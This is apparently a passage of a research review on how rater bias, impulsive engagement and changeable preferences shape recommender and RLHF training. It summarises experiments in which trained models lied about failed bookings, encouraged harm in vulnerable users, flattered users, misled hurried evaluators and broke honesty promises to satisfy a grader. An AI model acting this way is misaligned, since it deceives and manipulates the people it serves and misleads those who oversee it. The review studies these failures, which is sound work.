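If the expected welfare is negative, system 2 does not open the platform, and both quantities are zero. The table shows what happens when a platform changes its content.

| Content | v | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hard to stop watching | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
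| Even harder to stop watching | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawn out | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

A platform that measures only session length would count the second, third and fifth rows as similar successes, although welfare doubles in one and falls by more than half in the other two. The user suddenly quits between p = 0.8 and p = 0.85. If a platform can change only p, sessions are longest when welfare is exactly zero, here at p = 5/6, and any further increase makes the user quit.

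The drawn-out content in the last row involves no impulse. It could be a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that produces the longest sessions is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold interest for longer while giving less value per item.

More moreish content can leave users better off, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v = 2 + p and q stays at 0.8, welfare rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9. Sessions lengthen throughout. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising session length is nearly the best thing a platform could do for its users.

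The platform's only goal in this model is to make users happy. The harm comes from the platform's assumption that people stay because they want to, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. The model makes one optimistic assumption about users, that they can accurately predict how much a visit will benefit them. Someone who underestimates p would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off.

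Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to find out which kind of content a platform has. The platform can survey users after sessions of different lengths. Among long enough sessions, welfare rises with length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater than q. The platform can also insert a break into the feed. Users who still want to watch will carry on, while those held only by system 1 get a chance to leave, so many departures after breaks suggest moreish content. Finally, it can count how many people visit, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a warning sign.

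### What steering the system costs the user

Users who know that an algorithm learns from their behaviour can try to teach it what they want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead a user must plan for this to be worthwhile. In the model, the user's system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and system 1 decides how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm maximises total engagement and, after each response, updates its estimate of what kind of user it is serving.

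Suppose a user who is working prefers calm music, worth 10 points per recommendation, to a favourite singer, worth 8. The singer is distracting and keeps the user listening for ten minutes on average, compared with five for calm music. If the user accepts both, the algorithm will recommend the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, the user has to accept the singer less than half the time, giving up 8 points with each refusal.

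If most other users really do prefer the singer, the user gains from refusing only if

planning horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where the horizon is roughly the number of recommendations that the user takes into account. Here it must exceed 10/2, or 5. A refusal costs 8 points now and gains 2 points on each later recommendation, so it takes four later recommendations to pay for itself. If the singer were worth 9 points, the horizon would have to exceed 10. Users who plan less far ahead accept everything, and the algorithm learns to give them what holds them longest. Users with similar tastes can make steering easier for each other, because if there are enough of them the threshold no longer applies.

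A "not interested" button that takes a little effort to press can lower the required horizon, because the user can press it to express a preference and still accept some of the less suitable music. If pressing the button takes 1 point from the user's reward, the required horizon in this example falls from 5 to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves, so the figures leave out any losses while they learn these things. The model also applies to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that mostly offers validation may hold longer conversations than one that helps the user make progress, and a user who wants progress would have to turn down pleasant conversations to get it.

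### Changing standards

A user's standards can change during months of interaction, and the system may contribute to the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that takes actions, moves between states and collects rewards from one fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which determines the reward function the person currently applies. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

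In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. Seeing the content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who rates more of it at 100. If the system stops showing it, Bob goes back to the original ratings.

Suppose training adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over H steps, showing conspiracy content at every step earns −100 + 100 × (H − 1), and doing nothing earns 10 × H.

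| Horizon (steps) | Conspiracy content every time | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

For any horizon above 2, the best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep showing the content, even though Bob would have rejected this at the start. Bob's ratings are accurate at every step, and even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would not remove the incentive. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a person changes permanently from one of two standards to the other. If the person's long-run average rating can be higher after the change than without it, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

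Training could instead judge everything by the standard Bob had at the start. If Bob starts with the original standard, the system does nothing. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects the ratings, the best policy is to keep showing the content, and to draw Bob back in if Bob loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting new ratings may not help, because Bob would give the same ratings again.

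Judging by the initial standard can also push people away from that standard. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that optimises for his initial standard encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and rates each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

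Short horizons remove the incentive in Bob's case but create others, and no horizon is safe for every kind of influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later makes readers trust the recommendations less, so a system with a one-step horizon favours it, while a system with a longer horizon may not.

Chatbot training usually asks people to rate an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues consider this closest to judging by the final standard, the one the person holds at the end. In Bob's example, the final standard rewards influence even with a horizon of 1, because the changed Bob rates the content that changed him at 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Training a chatbot on single answers therefore doesn't remove the incentive to influence raters if one answer can persuade a rater to judge it by a different standard.

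Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including ones that use the standards a person would have developed without the system or that forbid any influence on standards. Each objective either permits influence that seems wrong in some example or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only option. Their most protective proposal accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every standard the person could come to hold, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that condition.

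The same numbers can also describe welcome influence. Carroll and colleagues replace Bob with Diana, who rates a nudge to exercise at −100 when tired but rates further nudges at 100 once energised. The mathematics is identical, yet many people would want the nudge. If Diana's trainer should act and Bob's system should not, a formula that treats the two cases alike will be wrong about one of them. These examples are deliberately simple and assume that the developer knows every standard and how it changes. They show that an objective can fail, but not how often real systems change what people want.

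### One set of ratings, several explanations

Suppose that during a year of training on user feedback, approval of a coding assistant rises and people spend longer with it. If its users see all of its work, err at random and keep the same standards, the assistant has improved. Users who see only part of the work, act on impulse or change their standards could produce the same data, and each explanation suggests a different check.

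| Users | What training may have favoured | A check |
|---|---|---|
| See only a log and trust it | Hiding failures | Show some users the full record and see whether approval falls |
| See only a log and distrust it | Padding the log, or extra work done for show | Verify the work independently and see whether shorter logs then rate as well |
| Continue on impulse | Replies that are hard to stop reading | Insert breaks and see how many people leave |
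| Change their standards | Persuading users to want what it offers | Ask new users to rate the same work |

The explanations can also overlap. Carroll and colleagues define a cognitive state broadly enough to include beliefs and moods, so when an answer persuades a rater, a developer could describe the result as a false belief or as a new standard. Showing the rater what really happened should restore the original rating if the cause is a false belief, but it may change nothing if the rater has adopted a new standard. The developer then has to decide whether the old or the new standard should count.

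## Experiments on systems trained or tuned against biased people

A rater model can show that flattering raters or hiding a failure would raise a system's ratings, but not that training will lead the system to do either. Researchers have tested whether it does in simple games, with simulated users and with people paid to check answers. Their results also test the Boltzmann-rational model, because a system can't exploit a rater who sees everything relevant and errs only at random.

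### Learning how people choose, then steering them

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to predict people's next choice in a game from their earlier choices and payoffs. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first. They used the predictive network in place of people because training the adversary required far more play than volunteers could provide. Finally, new volunteers played against the adversary.

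In one game, people chose repeatedly between two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, and it had to give each square exactly 25 payoffs over the game. It earned a reward whenever the person chose a target square the researchers had picked in advance. A Boltzmann-rational player who knew what the squares paid would choose each half the time. The 157 volunteers chose the target 70% of the time.

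The adversary tended to place the target's rewards on turns when the person was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square. For example, if someone usually went back to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, the adversary put the other square's reward on the next turn. People therefore judged the squares from an unrepresentative sample of their rewards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each option's value from the rewards it receives, was also vulnerable, choosing the target 73% of the time against an adversary trained on it.

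Steering was much less effective when the adversary had the wrong model of the player. The adversary trained on human choices got the Q-learning agent to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learning reached 58% against the network that imitated people.

In another game, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. Here the adversary knew nothing about the individual player and could choose only when the rare symbols appeared. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols late in the game, when previous players had made more mistakes. A model in which people grow less careful during a session predicts this increase in errors, whereas a Boltzmann model with a fixed β predicts the same number in any order.

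### An accurate model of bias can help or harm

Dezfouli and colleagues also showed that one model of human behaviour can be used to pursue opposite goals. In their third game, an investor received 20 units in each of ten rounds and decided how much to send to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. The researchers trained two adversaries to play the trustee, both against the same network that imitated investors.

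One adversary tried to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people had begun to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The other adversary tried to make both players' total earnings equal, and it left a smaller gap between them than random repayments did.

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024), people made judgments, such as whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a text was toxic, with the help of an AI recommendation. An explanation showed how much each detail of the case had counted towards the recommendation. Li and Yin trained small neural networks on the decisions of 272 people across four tasks to predict what a person would decide after seeing a given explanation. The predictions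 were right 65–79% of the time.

They then searched for explanations that would push people towards a chosen decision. They kept the recommendations the same, and each altered explanation still had to support its recommendation. Explanations chosen to turn people against a particular group, for instance by making them judge Black defendants more likely to reoffend, made people's errors significantly more unequal between groups in three of the four tasks. Explanations chosen to move people towards answers that were probably correct significantly raised their accuracy in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

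Participants did not rate either kind of altered explanation as significantly less useful, transparent or trustworthy than a standard one. A Boltzmann-rational judge who knew everything relevant would have made the same decisions whichever explanation came with the case. The participants knew less, so they had some reason to use the explanations, and they could not tell that someone had tuned the numbers.

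Training on human ratings has much the same structure as these experiments. The reward model learns to predict people's verdicts, and the policy trains against that model as the adversary did. Here too, a rater model that separates merit from bias can be used either to correct the bias or to exploit it. If a developer learns that flattery adds 1.5 points to an answer's apparent value, the developer can subtract 1.5 points from flattering answers, but a seller with the same estimate can work out how much worse a flattering answer can be and still seem as good. Li and Yin conclude that companies need to protect records of how people interact with AI, since anyone who has them can train such a model.

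### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users, which were language models prompted to react as a person might. The researchers converted these reactions into approvals and disapprovals, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. They trained it in repeated rounds with KTO, a method that learns from single approvals and disapprovals. In each round they collected feedback on the latest version and trained on it, until approval stopped rising.

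They built four settings, each with a weakness for the model to find.

- A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drug use, and approves of encouragement. The model learned to encourage the user and even to offer practical tips.
- A user asks for a flight booking, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it. The model learned to say that it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
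- A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoys it after trying. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- A user's political question reveals the user's own opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

The starting model was almost entirely harmless, apart from some cases in the third setting and some agreement with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers because KTO explores only by random sampling. Small variations on harmless answers were apparently enough to lead the policy to harmful ones.

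If these users had been Boltzmann-rational and had seen everything, their approval would have risen only when the answers improved. The model of a rater with a partial view predicts the deceptive inflation in the booking result, where the assistant hides a failure that the user can't see.

Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also made most users in the first setting sensible. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harm in that 2% and give the others appropriate advice. Suppose a harmful answer earns 1 point from a vulnerable user and loses 1 point with anyone else. A policy that treats everyone alike would average −0.96 points per harmful answer, so it would learn to avoid them. A policy that can recognise vulnerable users earns the full point each time by giving harmful answers only to them, however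 rare they are.

In the main version, each user's background implied either that the person was gullible or that they made their own decisions. The policy also learned to target vulnerable users when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible, so it could use other cues. Paid raters usually give a policy few such cues, while users reveal much more. Williams and colleagues expect a policy trained on paid raters to learn only the manipulative tactics that work on those raters on average.

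Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the starting model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on those tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to switch from lying about bookings to the subtler tactic of talking users out of making them.

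When the trained model was allowed to reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although it had not been trained on written reasoning. Harmful behaviour also emerged in models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not specific to one small model.

### Evaluators with a few minutes

In the same year, an experiment with human evaluators seemed to show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes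 to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the models with automated rewards rather than the evaluators' own verdicts. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Training barely improved the accuracy of the answers, but evaluators approved more of them and made more mistakes in judging them.

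| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A Boltzmann-rational evaluator with a fixed β would approve of these answers less than half the time, and equally often before and after training, since both versions were equally wrong. If training had only made answers harder to judge, β would have fallen and the approval rate would have moved towards 50% without passing it. The programming result fits that explanation. After training, the programs were more complicated and had fewer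 separate functions, and evaluators relied more on tests that the faulty programs passed. In the reading task, approval of wrong answers reached 65–70%, so something made them look right. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves.

Tiredness or lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

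Later work undermined the claim that this was ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to a few hundred tokens each. They estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. When they reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

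They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, so the fall in the original experiment probably depended on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

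Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, and that a limit on length may have encouraged dense programs. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that many developers have to shorten their texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The original team stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

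The two sets of results are consistent if training raises the model's score by whatever means are available. A model given the whole story could raise its score by being right, while one given only a fragment could do so only by sounding right. The evaluators' mistakes were real in either case, so the experiment still shows that people with limited time can come to approve more wrong answers after the model is trained. It provides little evidence about how often this happens when a model has the information it needs.

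*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. In marketplace tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and more often misled with selective true statements.

### A product update trained on user approval

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in a released product. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update of 25 April 2025 caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI noticed within days and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

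The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A change in weights can reverse an incentive even if neither signal changes. Suppose a flattering phrase lowers an answer's main score by 1 point and raises its user-feedback score by 1.5. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user feedback has 30%, the phrase changes the total reward by −0.7 + 0.45 = −0.25, so training discourages it. If each has 50%, the change is −0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25, so training encourages it.

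OpenAI's tests before release relied on some of the same information. The company gave the model to a small number of users and compared measures such as their ratings and how much they used it, and the results looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users seemed to like it. If users were Boltzmann-rational and saw everything relevant, their approval would have been good evidence of a better model. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

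This is the strongest evidence that the incentive matters with real users, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Another change involved memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, and the company saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse. Its account gives no figure for how much sycophancy increased or how much of the increase came from the ratings.

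### Models that side with their grader

Much of the training of recent models uses automated graders, which check, for example, whether a program passes its tests. A model trained this way might learn to do the task well, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards. The model's behavior looks the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about their grader. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both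 copies a coding task that neither could complete without breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the run. A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests in which the documents described a grader whose preferences in coding style differed from those of the users or developers, though its strength varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between users' and developers' preferences and did not mention a grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

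Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

These graders were not people, so the study does not measure whether models exploit human bias, but it suggests a quicker way they could. In the other training experiments, a policy learned to flatter because flattering answers had earned higher scores. A policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader could start flattering after reading that the grader likes flattery, without further rewards. A Boltzmann model of the grader also allows for this kind of change, but it implies that pleasing the grader would be harmless, because such a grader favours what the developer wants.

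### Manipulation on instruction

In other experiments, researchers instruct an AI system to influence people and measure how much their judgments change. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people. Participants read about a hypothetical purchase or emotional problem and rated four options, one of which was designed to be the best. They discussed the options with an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, then rated them again. Some assistants had instructions to help. Others had a hidden instruction to promote a particular harmful option, and some of these also had a list of psychological tactics.

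In financial decisions, about 60% of outcomes with the manipulative assistants were shifts to a harmful option, compared with 28% (36% in the abstract) with the helpful assistant. In emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Giving a manipulative assistant a list of tactics made little difference to these rates. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, although in the financial decisions 13% of those who used the simpler one and 29% of those who used the one with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive. Boltzmann-rational participants who understood the options would have favoured the best one whatever the assistant told them.

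The instructions offered the assistant 100 points for the target option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. These points were only text in a prompt and were not used for training. The trial shows that a language model can exploit people's weaknesses, but not that it would discover them by learning from ratings.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested GPT-4o with instructions to change people's political opinions, and found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Carroll, Foote and colleagues showed that a system can gain over a long horizon by changing what users want. Lasting changes of opinion make such a gain more plausible, though people's political opinions are not the standards they use to rate a chatbot. A system can also raise its ratings by agreeing with users, without changing their minds.

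### Real people, real ratings and a fair comparison

The studies differ in whose behaviour they measured and in what shaped the system.

| Study | Whose behaviour it measured | What shaped the system |
|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Volunteers | Training against a network that imitated people |
| Li and Yin | Paid participants | Optimisation against a network that predicted people's decisions |
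| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Training on those users' feedback |
| Wen and colleagues | Paid evaluators | Training on reward models or simple tests |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Training partly on users' feedback, with other changes |
| Højmark and colleagues | o3 and gpt-oss-120b | Reward training, then documents about the grader |
| Sabour and colleagues | Participants in a trial | Written instructions |

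None of these controlled experiments trained a chatbot on real people's ratings and then measured how it affected those people. The tests in which Shapira and colleagues optimised against reward models did not do this either, because reward models rather than people scored the answers.

Simulated users have whatever weaknesses their designers give them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their settings is unrealistic because its users always enjoy the harmful thing they try. If they had simulated Boltzmann-rational users with a full view, the model would have had nothing to exploit, but that result would have been equally weak evidence about people. The simulations show that training can find even a rare weakness, but they can't show how common that weakness is. The researchers argue that their results would matter even if only a small minority of people were vulnerable.

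A policy trained on a simulation may also do less well with people. In the game with two squares, the adversary got the network that imitated people to choose the target 76% of the time, but got the volunteers to choose it only 70% of the time. The loss was small, but the game had only two options, and the network was fitted to data from 484 people playing the same game. For simulated conversations, there is no comparable check against real people.

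Williams and colleagues say that repeating their study with real users would be expensive and might be unethical. A developer could avoid most of the harm by running a low-stakes version with a coding assistant. One group of raters would judge the assistant's work from its closing message, and another would judge the same work from the full record. The developer would then train a separate policy on each set of ratings. If the first policy hid more failures than the second, the developer would know that the raters' partial view caused the difference.

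## Deciding what counts as a bias

In these experiments, researchers usually knew which answer was correct or which option was best, so they could tell when people made mistakes. A developer with ordinary ratings rarely knows this, and has to decide what the true reward r is before writing down the bias term b. Theorists have proved that people's choices alone cannot determine r, so the developer also has to judge what raters value or how they err.

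### Ratings with no preference behind them

For some ratings there may be no true reward to find. Survey researchers have known this about opinions for decades. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave barely related answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when people rate AI systems, and that developers should check whether ratings reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort ratings into four types. Each example in the table comes from one person in the PRISM dataset who scored the same reply out of 100 more than once.

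| Type of rating | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer with caution |
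| Measurement artefact: the rating process failed, for example because the rater misread the reply | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference: the rating reflects the rater's values, even if these are not fully settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

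To tell these types apart, a developer can ask a rater the same thing under different conditions. If the rater scores the same item very differently later, they may have had no attitude. If the score changes with the wording, the rater probably constructed the preference. Swapping the order of two answers can expose shortcuts, and several items about the same value can show whether the rater has a coherent position on it. Repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 rating job and would identify raters who answer at random, but it would not separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

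Consistency tests also don't detect when raters interpret the question differently from one another. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can pass every test. Developers would need other methods to notice the difference, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the task.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater's scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, these figures don't show how common each type is overall. The classification also depends on their view of what people could plausibly care about. They decided that nobody has a real preference about a polite reply to "Hello",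 but a rater might like a greeting at the start of a conversation and find it irritating later.

Horter and colleagues assume that people hold true preferences and that a bias may hide them, whereas *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that alignment research should stop treating preferences as basic.

### When wording changes the rating

Ghafouri and colleagues also used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). They picked out three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to one request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

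Wording can add noise or bias. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters scored the two wordings more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual changes almost cancelled out. In the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording tended to push raters in one direction. That shift is a bias only if the two requests are equally harmful. One mentions ignoring alarms, which a rater could reasonably consider more reckless. A single researcher made these comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that others might disagree.

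They also ran a small survey in which 15 people scored two such pairs. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair. Two participants (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile. Even if both people had moved across the whole scale each time, the average would have shifted by only about 13 points, so the rest of the shift must have come from the other participants moving in the same direction by less than 15 points each. The survey is too small to show how common such shifts are.

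### Removing inconsistent raters

According to the summary of the paper by Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. The detailed results support a smaller shift in ratings. The more consistent half of raters gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

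Ghafouri and colleagues simulated verdicts from panels of five raters, counting a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 requests (11%) when they used only the more consistent raters, and on 11 requests when they used only the less consistent ones. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two together. These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, for which a small shift can change the majority.

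The measure of inconsistency has a weakness too, because it can make careful raters look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random groups of requests. But the requests within a theme were meant to range from mild to severe. A rater who scores five of them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be judging each one carefully, yet looks less consistent than a harsher rater who gives all five 90. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove people who make finer distinctions, and the measure itself may create part of the link between consistency and harshness.

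Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers can't fix inconsistency by recruiting a different kind of person.

### Is this only a weak preference?

A defender of the Boltzmann-rational model could say that it already allows for changeable ratings. If a rater picks answer A over answer B 75% of the time, the formula scores A 1.1 points higher at β = 1, which seems a fair description of a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the rater weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions, such as favoring kindness one day and brevity another.

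Raters can choose A 75% of the time without preferring it, for instance by always picking the first answer when A happens to come first 75% of the time. Raters with no view cause a different error. If half of all raters choose at random and the other half choose A 90% of the time, A wins 70% of comparisons. A's fitted lead under the Boltzmann-rational model is then about 0.8 points, instead of the 2.2 that the raters with a preference would imply.

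A more detailed rater model could include some people who choose at random and others who favour the first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that they don't remove the need to distinguish the four types, because each calls for different treatment. For instance, a developer should discard a non-attitude but rewrite a misleading question. A single rating of each item can't show which treatment is right, however detailed the model.

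### What raters are for

Even a stable, sincere preference may count as a bias, depending on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters.

- As an extension of the developer, a rater judges answers as the developer would if there were time to judge them all. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 model InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.
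- As evidence, a rater helps the developer find out something, such as whether an answer is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves in 2022, and did not filter them by agreement.
- As an authority, a rater helps decide how the system should behave, as a member of a group that represents the public. The group's decision counts because of who made it, even if the developer disagrees.

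Suppose a user asks about a mole that has changed shape. Two answers advise seeing a doctor soon, one warmly and the other bluntly. The rater prefers the warm one.

| Role of the rater | When the preference for warmth is an error | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer | When the developer would have chosen the blunt answer | Overrule the rater |
| Evidence about facts | When the task was to pick the more accurate answer | Correct for the effect of tone |
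| Evidence about a community's preferences | When it misrepresents what the community prefers | Recruit a more representative group |
| Authority | Only when something went wrong in the process, such as an unrepresentative choice of raters | Accept a properly made decision |

A bias-aware rater model would therefore need a different b for the same person and the same pair of answers, depending on the rater's role. On matters of tone, Coyne recommends treating raters mainly as an extension of the developer, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like, because no tone is objectively correct and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound. On politically controversial questions, Coyne recommends treating raters as authorities.

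More broadly, Coyne proposes collecting separate ratings for separate qualities. Raters could then score the mole answers once for accuracy and once for tone. A liking for warmth would be a bias in the accuracy rating but part of the true reward in the tone rating. If the developer asks only which answer is better, the rater's choice mixes accuracy and tone.

Separate ratings would still leave some disagreements about meaning. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found that people who all value truthfulness define it in conflicting ways. It also found outright disagreement about how human-like a model should be, which could affect how raters respond to a warm tone.

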